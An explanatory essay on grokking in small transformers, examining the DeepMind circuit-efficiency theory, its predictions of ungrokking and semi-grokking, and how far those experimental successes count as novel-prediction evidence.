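# Successful Novel Predictions as Evidence for Theories of Deep-Learning Training Dynamics: The Case of Grokking

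## Grokking, and what counts as a novel prediction

Grokking is a sudden improvement in a neural network's performance long after training seems finished. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Normally the network also improves on other examples during training, and its performance changes little once it fits the training examples almost perfectly. A network that groks fits its training examples early but does badly on other examples for a long time, then becomes nearly perfect on those too, with no new data and no change in the training procedure.

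Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on part of a table of results, such as division modulo 97, and tested it on the missing entries. Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps round at 97 the way the hours wrap round at 12. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. When they trained the network on half the table, its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million.

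Power and colleagues deliberately chose extreme settings for that run to show how late the improvement can start. With plenty of training data, the two accuracies rose more or less together. The long gap appeared when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could learn the rule in the time allowed. On one of their tasks, combining permutations of five objects, using 1% less training data near that minimum increased the training time needed by 40–50%.

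In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed an explanation of grokking. They used it to predict two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported, and then produced both in experiments. They wrote that they knew of no other explanation of grokking that had achieved a comparable success. How much this success should count in the theory's favour is partly a question about neural networks and partly a much older question about evidence.

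### The modular-addition task

The main task in the DeepMind experiments was addition modulo 113, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues had studied earlier the same year in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network is given two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the correct output is 37. The entire task consists of 113 × 113 = 12,769 such pairs.

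Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 of them, and kept the other 8,940 or so for testing. Training accuracy is the share of training pairs that the network gets right, and test accuracy, which Power and colleagues call "validation accuracy", is the same measure for the test pairs. Because the task is finite, test accuracy here covers every pair the network didn't train on, whereas in most of machine learning it is an estimate from a sample.

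A random guess is right once in 113 tries, or just under 1% of the time. In these runs, training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. The same thing happened from five different random starting points. Early in training, the network behaves much like a lookup table, which gives correct answers only for the entries it holds. Later, it can also add pairs it was not trained on. Training accuracy doesn't reveal this change because the network fits the same 3,830 examples at both stages.

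Why would anything go on changing once every training answer is right? The reason lies in what the network puts out. For the pair (100, 50) it gives 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and these scores are the logits. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. To turn logits into probabilities, one raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the logit for 37 is 5 points above the other 112, which are all equal. The probability of 37 is then

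$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+112} \approx 0.57.$$

With a gap of 10 points, the probability on the right answer is about 0.995. Accuracy is the same in both cases, since 37 has the highest logit in both. But training reduces the loss rather than working on accuracy directly. The loss for each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, and it falls from 0.56 to 0.005 as the gap widens. A network with perfect training accuracy can therefore still lower its loss by making its logits larger.

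The simplest way to get larger logits is to have larger weights. If all the weights are written out as one long vector θ, the length of that vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is the parameter norm. Weight decay is a penalty on it. Varma and colleagues write the total that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^{2},$$

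where the first term is the loss just described and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term drives the weights up and the second drives them down. Training can settle only where the two are in balance, which may be a long way from where the network stood when it first got every training pair right. The DeepMind explanation starts from this balance.

Weight decay clearly matters. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. It is harder to say how essential weight decay is to grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without this kind of penalty, yet the million-step run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay.

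### Five explanations of one curve

By September 2023, less than two years after the OpenAI paper, Varma and colleagues could list five kinds of explanation for why test accuracy rises so late. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) attributed the delay to the slow learning of a good internal representation, and *Omnigrok* (2022) to a mismatch between training and test loss when the weights start out large. Others proposed sudden spikes in the loss, a random walk among equally good solutions, or the greater simplicity of the general rule. Most of these explanations were devised to fit the same known curve, so the curve is little help in choosing between them.

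More research has not settled the matter. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) selected 45 of 241 articles for close review and concluded that several mechanisms may be at work at different stages of training. Because the question is still open, grokking is a good test case for what confirms an explanation. It also takes little compute to reproduce, the task is small enough to check in full, and researchers can inspect the trained network to work out how it adds, as Nanda and colleagues did. If it is hard to say which evidence should decide between theories of grokking, it is unlikely to be easier for a large language model.

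### Prediction, accommodation, retrodiction, forecast

Philosophers of science have debated since the nineteenth century whether a result supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if the theory was made to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in older usage a prediction was a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was built, and an accommodation was a consequence that somebody had already verified. Later writers focused less on when a consequence was verified and more on what information was used to build the theory.

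Here, a novel prediction is a consequence of a theory about a result that was unknown when the theory was built, or that the theorist did not use in building it. The example in grokking is ungrokking. Varma and colleagues reasoned that a network that had already grokked would fall back to poor test accuracy if they trained it further on a small enough part of its data, and only then looked for the effect.

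Accommodation means building or adjusting a theory to fit results already known. The DeepMind paper also contains an example. To illustrate their theory, Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with one component that memorises and one that generalises. The simulated test loss falls late, as in real grokking, but it does so because they chose starting values that make the generalising component learn slowly. They leave open why generalising solutions develop slowly in real networks.

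Retrodiction is the derivation of an already known result from a theory. Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay is one of several pressures that together set the speed of the late change, which implies that grokking should take longer when weight decay is weaker. Power and colleagues had already found this, and Varma and colleagues cite them for it. Accommodation and retrodiction can overlap, since a theorist who has adjusted a theory to fit a fact can always derive the fact from it. The derivation alone does not show whether the fact helped to shape the theory, which is the difference that matters.

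A curve-fit forecast needs no theory of the mechanism. It extends a formula fitted to past data. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, measured how many steps a network took to generalise when it trained on a fraction *r* of all possible examples, and fitted the power law

$$t(r) = a\,r^{-\gamma} + b,$$

with *a*, *b* and γ as constants to be read off from the data. They used it to decide when to give up on a run: if a network had trained for 1,000 steps beyond the fitted time and still not generalised, they could stop. The formula is useful for this whether or not anyone knows why small training sets slow the network down.

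Forecasts of this kind depend on the choice of formula. Power and colleagues describe the growth in training time as exponential. Varma and colleagues call it super-exponential, or steeper than any exponential. A power law in *r* also behaves this way as *r* shrinks towards zero. The curves can look much alike over a narrow range of training-set sizes, but they diverge at the smaller sizes, where runs take longest and measurements are fewest.

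The same formula can also be a curve fit in one paper and a theory's prediction in another. Notsawo and colleagues note that Žunkovič and Ilievski had predicted the power-law form in 2022. Whether a number counts as a curve-fit forecast or a theory's prediction depends on where it came from, not on how accurate it is.

### Three senses of "novel"

In the strictest sense, which philosophers call temporal novelty, a result is novel if nobody knew of it when the theorist built the theory. Varma and colleagues claim this kind of novelty for ungrokking and for semi-grokking (a delayed rise to middling test accuracy), saying that as far as they know, nobody had reported either one before.

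In a weaker sense, a prediction is novel if the theorist did not know of the result when making it. Suppose a student in another laboratory had seen a grokked network's test accuracy collapse in 2022 and recorded it in an unpublished log. Someone would already have observed ungrokking, but the people who derived it would not have known, so they could not have fitted their theory to it.

In the weakest sense, called use-novelty, the theorist may already know the result but must not have used it to build the theory. The standard example comes from astronomy. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and Newton's theory did not straightforwardly account for the whole shift. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein published general relativity, which does account for it. The philosopher Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that the shift,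 although retrodicted, should still count as a novel fact for Einstein's theory because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. According to *State of the field*, a 2013 review of the debate, arguments of this kind led philosophers to replace the temporal sense with use-novelty.

The senses are nested, since a result unknown to everyone was unknown to the theorist, and a theorist cannot have built a theory on a result that he or she did not know. Neither implication holds in reverse. The senses also differ in how well an outsider can check them. Publication dates give a fair idea of whether the field already knew a result. Establishing use-novelty requires knowing how the theorist reached the theory, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knew the result may have tailored the theory to it without noticing. Some philosophers therefore fall back on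 the middle sense, which depends only on whether the theorist knew the result.

In 1974, Alan Musgrave proposed judging novelty against rival theories, without regard to the theorist. He counted a consequence of a theory as novel if the best rival theory of the day did not share it. By that standard, ungrokking is novel only if the other explanations of grokking do not also imply it, no matter how surprising it was.

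Whichever sense of novelty one adopts, whether ungrokking counts as novel depends on how one describes it. Researchers described in 1989 how a network can lose an old skill when it trains on new material, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Varma and colleagues present ungrokking as a special case of this. Their claim to novelty rests on three more specific predictions: forgetting should occur even when the experimenter only removes training examples, it should come abruptly as the remaining set shrinks past a critical size, and the strength of weight decay should not affect how far test accuracy falls.

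## The circuit-efficiency theory and how its predictions were derived

All three of those predictions come from an argument about how a network can still lower its loss after it gets every training pair right. The argument starts with the fitting term of the loss, known as cross-entropy. If $o_y$ is the logit for answer $y$ and $y^*$ is the right answer, the cross-entropy on one training pair is

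$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{y\neq y^*} e^{\,o_y-o_{y^*}}\Bigr).$$

When the network answers correctly, $o_{y^*}$ is the largest logit and every difference in the exponents is negative. Multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 makes each difference more negative, so the cross-entropy falls. Varma and colleagues prove this for any network with perfect training accuracy. The proof doesn't depend on how the network arrives at its answers, so it holds for a lookup table as much as for a circuit that performs the addition. Scaling the logits up further always lowers the loss, but by amounts that shrink quickly. In the earlier example with 113 possible answers, widening the gap between the right logit and the rest from 10 to 15 lowers the loss by only about 0.005, roughly a hundredth of the reduction from widening it from 5 to 10. With weight decay, the weights stop growing at the size where a further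 increase would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the cross-entropy.

Suppose the network contains two circuits that both get the training pairs right. Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean one way of reaching low loss, and Rohin Shah, answering questions about their work, called it a core assumption that one network can learn several in parallel. One circuit is more efficient than the other if it needs less norm to produce the same logits. Slightly weakening the inefficient circuit, and strengthening the efficient one just enough to keep the training logits the same, leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but reduces the norm, so the total loss falls. Gradient descent, which moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, will therefore keep shifting norm from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one, even though the network's answers to the training pairs stay the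 same.

Later work supports the role of weight decay without relying on circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. Its only training example has all three inputs equal to 1 and a target of 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example perfectly, including (3, 0, 0), but only (1, 1, 1) gives the correct sum for all inputs. Of the weights that fit, (1, 1, 1) also has the smallest norm, about 1.73, compared with 3 for (3, 0, 0). From every starting point, the weights first reached a sum of 3 and then moved directly towards (1, 1, 1).

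Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a more general result for very weak weight decay. Under mild conditions, the weights first move as they would without weight decay until they settle, then drift slowly towards a smaller norm over a time inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. The proof does not show that the solution with the smaller norm is also the one that generalises. The smaller-norm solution does generalise in the three-weight model, but for modular addition Varma and colleagues had to argue that it would.

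### Three ingredients

According to the circuit-efficiency theory, three conditions are sufficient for grokking: the network can form both a memorising and a generalising circuit, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it develops more slowly. At first the network relies mostly on the memorising circuit, so test accuracy is poor. Once the generalising circuit exists, gradient descent moves norm into it, and test accuracy rises.

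Work on modular addition had already supported two of these ingredients. Nanda and colleagues had identified the generalising circuit, which adds using sines and cosines, and had shown that it keeps strengthening long after training accuracy is perfect. Earlier in 2023, Davies, Langosco and Krueger had proposed three similar ingredients in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, but one of them was an unspecified preference for the generalising circuit. Varma and colleagues instead use efficiency, which makes that preference measurable.

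The norm of real networks tends to fall as they grok. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which covers addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, the median norm when test accuracy passed 95% was 0.42 times the norm when training accuracy passed 99%. We would expect this if the generalising circuit needs a smaller norm to produce the same logits. But the measurement covers the whole network, and some of the fall may come from weight decay shrinking weights that neither circuit needs. Varma and colleagues suggest this happened during part of one of their runs, when the logits of both circuits rose while the norm fell.

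### The two-circuit simulation

Varma and colleagues checked that the three ingredients are enough by building a simulation with little more than two circuits, each a fixed lookup table. For a training pair, both tables give a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to the other 112. For a test pair, the generalising table gives the 1 to the right answer and the memorising table gives it to a wrong one. The model multiplies the generalising table by a strength $w_G$ and the memorising table by a strength $w_M$, then adds the results. Training changes only these two strengths. On a training pair, the right answer gets a logit of $w_G + w_M$. On a test pair, the right answer gets $w_G$ and the wrong answer gets $w_M$, so the model is right only when $w_G$ is larger than $w_M$.

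The model also includes a rule relating a circuit's strength to its norm. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^{\kappa}$, so doubling the weights of a two-layer network makes its outputs four times as large. By analogy, the simulated norm of a circuit at strength $w$ is $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $P$ is its norm at strength 1. A circuit with a lower $P$ is more efficient. Varma and colleagues set $P_G = 1$, $P_M = 2$ and κ = 1.2. A κ of 1.2 cannot be a number of layers, and they say they chose many of the model's settings for simplicity.

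With these numbers one can work out where training should end up. The weight-decay penalty is proportional to

$$w_G^{5/3}\cdot 1^2 + w_M^{5/3}\cdot 2^2,$$

since 2/1.2 is 5/3. Suppose the two strengths have to sum to 9, which puts the probability of the right answer on training pairs at nearly 99%. If the memorising circuit supplies all 9, the penalty is about 156. If the generalising circuit supplies all 9, it is about 39. The cheapest division is 8 for the generalising circuit and 1 for the memorising circuit, at a penalty of 36. Keeping a little of the inefficient circuit is worthwhile because each extra unit of strength costs more than the one before. Varma and colleagues prove that for κ below 2, the best strengths are proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$, which is $P^{-3}$ here. A circuit that costs twice as much ends up with an eighth of the strength.

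All of these divisions fit the training pairs equally well, but their results on test pairs differ greatly. With all 9 units in the memorising circuit, the right answer to a test pair gets a probability of about 1 in 8,000. With the 8-to-1 division, the probability is about 96%.

This gives the end point but not the delay. To produce a delay, Varma and colleagues made each strength the product of two numbers, called subweights, and let gradient descent adjust them. Each subweight grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other. In both circuits one subweight starts at 0, so that all logits start at 0. The other starts at 1 in the memorising circuit and at 0.005 in the generalising circuit, so the memorising circuit's first step is 200 times as large.

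The memorising circuit therefore grows first and soon fits the training pairs. It stops growing when strengthening it further would increase the norm penalty by as much as it reduced the cross-entropy. The generalising circuit is still close to zero and can improve the fit by the same amount with hardly any increase in norm, so it keeps growing. As its subweights increase, they speed up each other's growth. By about step 2,500 the circuit has begun to grow significantly, and it then replaces most of the memorising circuit. The total norm falls, and the test loss falls too, long after the training loss did.

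Varma and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. When they raised $P_G$ to 4, making the generalising circuit the less efficient one, that circuit stayed weak and the test loss stayed high. Even at the best division, it would have had only an eighth of the memorising circuit's strength, too little to change any answer. When they restored $P_G$ to 1 but started the generalising circuit's subweight at 1 as well, the test loss fell together with the training loss. The simulation shows only that these ingredients can produce grokking, because Varma and colleagues built each one into it.

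### Why the number of examples matters

The simulation assumes the norms of 1 and 2. To make predictions about real networks, Varma and colleagues had to explain why the generalising circuit should be more efficient, and their explanation depends on the size of the training set, *D*.

Adding training examples should, on average, leave a network's efficiency unchanged or reduce it. If a network trained on 1,001 pairs were more efficient than one trained on only the first 1,000, it would fit those 1,000 pairs about as well with a smaller norm, and so would have a lower loss on them. But training on the 1,000 pairs should already have found that solution.

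Adding a new pair to the training set requires a change only if the network gets that pair wrong. The generalising circuit, which performs the addition, will get it right. The memorising circuit holds answers only for the first 1,000 pairs, so it will almost certainly get the new one wrong, and the network needs more norm to store the answer. As *D* grows, the memorising circuit therefore needs more norm to produce a given logit, while the generalising circuit needs the same amount.

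For the two circuits' efficiencies to cross, memorising must also be more efficient at small dataset sizes. Varma and colleagues assume that it is for very small training sets, such as those with fewer than five examples, because a handful of answers is extremely easy to store. There should then be a critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Gradient descent should produce a network that mostly generalises when the training set is well above this size, and one that mostly memorises, without grokking, when it is well below. On a task with few possible inputs, even the complete set might be smaller than $D_{\text{crit}}$, in which case memorising would always be more efficient.

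The reasoning explains why a crossing point should exist, but not how to calculate its location. Varma confirmed this when Filan asked him on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. For addition modulo 113, the DeepMind team estimated $D_{\text{crit}}$ from measured norms, and Shah put it at roughly 500 to 1,000 of the 12,769 pairs.

### The four predictions

Varma and colleagues' prediction P1 is the theory's premise that the memorising circuit's efficiency should fall as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit's should stay constant. This prediction is not very surprising, but the other three depend on it. If the generalising circuit also lost efficiency with every added example, the two efficiencies might never cross.

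P2 predicts ungrokking. If a grokked network continues training on a subset of its data smaller than $D_{\text{crit}}$, the memorising circuit needs less parameter norm than the generalising one, so gradient descent should move norm back into it until test accuracy collapses. The subset contains no new examples, and the generalising circuit already fits all of it. According to the theory, the shift occurs only because storing a few hundred answers takes less norm than computing the sums.

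The theory also implies that the change should be abrupt. If one trains networks to convergence on subsets of many sizes, final test accuracy should be high above $D_{\text{crit}}$ and close to chance below it, with a steep change around the threshold. In the two-circuit model, the answer to a test pair depends only on which circuit is stronger, so a small shift in their relative efficiency near the crossing point is enough to reverse the answer.

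P3 is that the strength of weight decay should not affect networks' final test accuracy after ungrokking. The formula for the best strengths contains *P* and κ but not α, the multiplier on the weight-decay penalty. Raising α makes both circuits smaller but does not change the ratio between them. $D_{\text{crit}}$ should therefore stay the same, and so should final test accuracy at each subset size. The prediction requires some weight decay, since with α at zero there would be no penalty to favour either circuit. The strength of weight decay may still affect how long ungrokking takes. P3 is perhaps the least obvious of the four predictions, because weight decay drives the process and one might expect more of it to help a network keep a general solution.

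The theory allows P4, semi-grokking, but does not require it. When a network trains from scratch on about $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples, its two circuits are equally efficient, and κ determines whether it should end up with one circuit or a mixture. Suppose both circuits have a norm of 1 at strength 1, and their strengths must sum to 8. With κ = 1.2, a single circuit at strength 8 has a penalty of 32, while two circuits at strength 4 have a combined penalty of about 20, so the network should end up with a mixture. With κ = 4, a single circuit has a penalty of about 2.8 and an even split has a penalty of 4, so the network should end up with only one circuit. The dividing line is κ = 2 because the penalty grows as the square of the norm. Filan compared this to investing, where one spreads money around if returns are diminishing and puts it all in the best option if they are increasing.

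If the network ends up using only one circuit, an experimenter sees ordinary grokking or no grokking. Only a mixture of circuits can produce a late rise to middling accuracy. The simulation doesn't show which outcome to expect in a real network, because Varma and colleagues chose its κ of 1.2. They say their theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking, so a failure to find it would not have refuted the theory.

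Even a mixture of the two circuits does not fully explain semi-grokking in the sense of middling test accuracy. In the two-circuit model every test pair gets the same two logits, so accuracy should jump from 0 to 100% when the generalising circuit overtakes the memorising one. Varma pointed this out on the podcast as a place where the theory breaks down. Accuracy in real networks passes through intermediate values because the generalising circuit is more confident on some pairs than on others, and the model leaves out this variation.

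### What the derivation takes for granted

Some of the assumptions behind these predictions are known to be false. In the model, each circuit has its own norm, and the two interact only when their logits are added at the end. Varma told Filan that this is "completely unrealistic", but that the simplified model still makes pretty good predictions. In real networks the circuits share weights. Much of a network's norm sits in the same weights when it memorises and when it later generalises, far more than chance would produce. Varma thought the circuits might be closer to cannibalising each other than to growing and shrinking separately. Successful predictions can therefore support only the looser claim that weight decay moves a network towards whichever way of fitting the data needs less norm, not the claim that the circuits are independent.

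The theory also assumes that circuits fall into two clusters with nothing in between. If there were a circuit that got half of the unseen pairs right, with an efficiency between those of the two clusters, norm could shift through it in stages, and the sharp changes in P2 would become gradual. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation relies on there being no such circuits. In comments on the post announcing their paper, Shah wrote that he still believed this assumption, but that the paper supported it less clearly than some of his other views and that he could imagine later evidence overturning it.

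Shah was less confident about κ. The team had at first expected the norm and logits of real circuits to follow the power law used in the simulation, but he wrote that almost every piece of evidence they collected seemed to contradict it, unless they were measuring the wrong thing. This matters little for P1 or the direction of P2, which need only a ranking of the circuits by efficiency. It matters more for P3. Suppose the memorising circuit were more efficient at producing small logits and the generalising circuit more efficient at producing large ones. Stronger weight decay leads to smaller logits, so it could change which circuit was more efficient, and $D_{\text{crit}}$ would move. The simulation excludes this by giving both circuits the same κ. In a real network, P3 requires at least that the ranking stay the same over the range of weight decay tested.

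The derivation also assumes that training finds the efficient solution when one exists. It compares end points and gives little information about whether gradient descent will reach them from a given start. Varma and colleagues found that circuits of the same kind differed in efficiency from one random starting point to another, so $D_{\text{crit}}$ also differs between runs.

The assumption of weight decay has drawn the most direct challenge. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay and finished with a larger norm than they started with, and presents this as evidence against the efficiency account. The result does show that a network can grok without its norm falling. But efficiency compares the parameter norms of two circuits that produce equal logits, whereas the paper compares a network's final norm with its initial norm. Without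 weight decay, nothing limits the logits, so the norm can keep growing whichever circuit the network is using.

Varma and colleagues had already conceded that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete. A second pressure of the kind they suggest, such as gradient descent itself favouring certain solutions, would account for grokking at α = 0, but it may conflict with P3. If that pressure depended on something other than circuit norm, changing α would change the balance between it and weight decay, which could shift the critical dataset size.

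## What the experiments found, and which predictions failed

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on addition modulo 113, using a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it represented each symbol as a list of 128 numbers. They trained it with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent with weight decay. Every update used the entire training set, so each epoch was a single step. They kept weight decay at 1.0 except where they varied it.

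### Measuring the efficiency of each circuit

P1 makes a separate claim about each circuit, so the team needed networks that contained only one circuit. They trained some networks on pairs with random answers, which can only be memorised. Random answers follow no rule, so the team assumed that a fully trained network used its whole norm to store them. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the sine-and-cosine method of addition.

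They repeated this for many dataset sizes, weight decays and random starting points. They recorded each network's norm and its logit for the right answer, then compared networks with similar logits. Memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store. The norm of generalising networks did not depend on dataset size. P1 predicts both results.

The measurements also support the assumption that memorising requires a smaller norm than generalising when there is little to memorise. The norms of the memorising networks covered a much wider range than those of the generalising networks, and the lowest were below what a generalising network needed. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 examples for $D_{\text{crit}}$ comes from the same data. Shah, answering questions about the work of Varma and colleagues, said that generalising networks usually had norms between 27 and 33, and that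 memorising networks reached those norms with 500 to 1,000 examples.

In one graph, which plots all the generalising networks together, networks with larger norms do not have larger logits, which seems to contradict the theory. Varma and colleagues attribute this to differences between random starting points. For example, one starting point might lead to a logit of 20 at norm 28 and 24 at norm 30, while a less efficient one leads to 16 at norm 30 and 20 at norm 32. The logit rises with the norm for each starting point, but the four results together show no trend. In the real data, runs that differed only in weight decay did show the expected rise.

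A weaker part of the design is the use of random answers as a stand-in for real memorising. Because order doesn't matter in addition, a memorising circuit could store one answer for both 100 + 50 and 50 + 100, and Varma and colleagues mention that some do. A network trained on random answers can't do this. The difference probably matters little near $D_{\text{crit}}$, because in a random set of 1,000 pairs only about 8% also appear in reverse order. Shah raised the more general worry that a memorising circuit may behave differently in a network that is also learning to add than in one that only memorises. The measurements support P1 well for the two kinds of network tested, but they don't show how the circuits behave when they share weights.

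### Ungrokking and weight decay

For P2 and P3, the team first trained a network on all 12,769 pairs. They then continued training on a small subset until the network stopped changing, and measured its test accuracy. The network had not strictly grokked in the first stage, because training on every pair left no test pairs on which it could improve late. But it had learned the generalising circuit, which is all the prediction requires.

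Test accuracy stayed high when the subset was large enough and fell almost to zero when it was too small. The team repeated the experiment with several strengths of weight decay, and the curves of accuracy against subset size nearly coincided, as P3 predicts.

The team also ran 70 trials, using ten random seeds at each of seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. At the smallest sizes, the networks lost the ability to add pairs outside the subset, and at intermediate sizes they ended with middling accuracy on those pairs. Accuracy was about 70% with subsets of 800 to 1,000 pairs. Those sizes fall within the range of 500 to 1,000 that the team got from the norms of entirely different networks, and this match may be the closest the theory comes to a numerical success. The range is wide, though, and the team did not present the match as a test.

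It is less clear that the fall in accuracy is as abrupt as P2 requires. On AXRP (2024), Varma said that one way ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting is that accuracy does not decline smoothly as the dataset shrinks. Yet in the appendix to their paper, Varma and colleagues describe a smooth relationship between dataset size and final accuracy after ungrokking. They suggest that the generalising circuit may determine the output for steadily more inputs as the dataset grows.

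The two descriptions are compatible if the curve is smooth but steep. The relative strength of the circuits did change fast, as the team measured a ratio of the generalising logit to the memorising logit that varied by six orders of magnitude over the ungrokking runs. But they never said in advance how steep the curve had to be, so a gentler slope might also have counted as a phase transition. This makes P2 easier to satisfy than it sounds.

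Nine further tasks, drawn from modular arithmetic and from combining permutations, gave similar but less consistent results. The team trained on the full dataset and then for 100,000 steps on a subset. Accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero. For most tasks, the subset size at which it fell did not depend on weight decay. The theory makes no exception for particular tasks, so those where the size did depend on weight decay count against P3 unless something else explains them.

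One possible explanation is that some runs were too short. Varma told Filan he was fairly sure that ungrokking takes longer when weight decay is weaker, although the team had not published that result. With a fixed limit of 100,000 steps, test accuracy could still have been falling in networks with weak weight decay when training stopped, which would make the threshold appear to depend on weight decay. A more damaging possibility is that the circuits' ranking changes with the size of the logits. In that case, the threshold really does depend on weight decay, and longer training would not remove the discrepancy.

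### Semi-grokking

P4 was the hardest prediction to test. Grokking takes far longer as the training set shrinks, and $D_{\text{crit}}$ was well below the size of the smallest training set on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. Even at the right size, the balance between the circuits is easily upset and differs from one random starting point to the next.

The team therefore trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, all above their estimate of the typical $D_{\text{crit}}$. They hoped that a few of the 200 networks would by chance have an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one, so that the two circuits were about equally efficient.

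At least six runs, or 3%, showed clear semi-grokking when training ended. In one of them, test accuracy rose late and settled at 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or climbed through several plateaus, before they generalised perfectly. Varma and colleagues examined one of these, which had 1,532 training pairs and which they call cherry-picked. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 3,830 pairs needed only around 10,000 epochs to generalise.

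The sudden drop in norm fits the efficiency idea fairly well. The team guesses that the network had found a second generalising circuit, more efficient than the first but slower to learn, and that each plateau in the other runs ended the same way. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the plateaus. They had predicted a balance between memorising and generalising, not a succession of increasingly efficient generalising circuits.

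The guess also weakens the evidence for P4, which is about the network at convergence, when it has stopped changing. Varma and colleagues expected that with more training, many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully, and many of the runs that had not generalised at all would have done so at least partly. If the six semi-grokking runs were still on their way to 100%, they show only that a network can pause at middling accuracy for a very long time, not that the two circuits can share a network permanently.

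The ungrokking runs that ended at intermediate accuracy are better evidence for a lasting mixture, because ungrokking reaches its final state much sooner. The team looked for semi-grokking only in modular addition, but took ungrokking on the nine other tasks as some evidence that semi-grokking would occur there too.

### Two values for one threshold

The two experiments implied different values of $D_{\text{crit}}$, which should not happen if it depended only on the task and the network. One semi-grokking run ended at about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 training pairs, whereas ungrokking gave the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that $D_{\text{crit}}$ is "an oversimplified concept", because the point of balance also depends on where a network starts.

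"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" also gives some evidence about which figure is closer to the theory's critical dataset size. It compared each ungrokking run with a network trained on the same subset from random weights, and the network that started with the generalising circuit always ended with a lower training loss. The networks with random starts had therefore not found the best available solution, which is the one the theory describes. On this reading, 800 to 1,000 is the better estimate, and semi-grokking appeared at larger sizes because those networks were stuck with inefficient generalising circuits.

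This defends the idea of a threshold but narrows what the threshold can predict. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, a network that can already add will mostly continue to do so, while a new network may take millions of epochs to learn, if it learns at all. Knowing the exact value of $D_{\text{crit}}$ would therefore not be enough to predict the outcome of an ordinary training run of reasonable length.

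Later papers can confuse whether a network can ever generalise from a dataset with whether it does so within a given training time. *When Data Falls Short* puts the critical size for modular addition and subtraction at about 25% of all pairs and calls generalisation below that size impossible, citing the DeepMind paper among its sources for the figure. Its own runs lasted at most 30,000 epochs. The DeepMind run with 1,532 pairs used only 12% of the data but reached 100% test accuracy after about 600 times as many epochs. The 25% figure is therefore better understood as the smallest dataset that works within a given training time. The threshold also depends on the network. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that wider networks could generalise from fewer examples.

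### Problems with measuring the circuits

In a network that contains both circuits, the team needed some way to tell how strong each one was. They used the fact that the sine-and-cosine method can only produce logits of a particular form. For the pair $(a, b)$, it gives a possible answer $c$ a logit built from terms

$$\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Bigr), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 56.$$

When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so all these cosines equal 1. For a wrong answer, at least some of them are usually much smaller. The team took the network's logits for all 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million numbers, and attributed the part that matched these waves to the generalising circuit. They attributed the rest to the memorising circuit, because they didn't know how networks memorise and couldn't recognise it directly.

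Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is biased. On training pairs, both circuits raise the logit of the right answer, so their outputs overlap and the measure attributes some of the memorising circuit's output to the generalising one. In semi-grokking runs, the remainder, which is attributed to the memorising circuit, often gave large negative logits to the right answers on training pairs. The team think the bias probably caused this. The measure also uses only the right answer's logit, although the loss depends on how far that logit is above the others.

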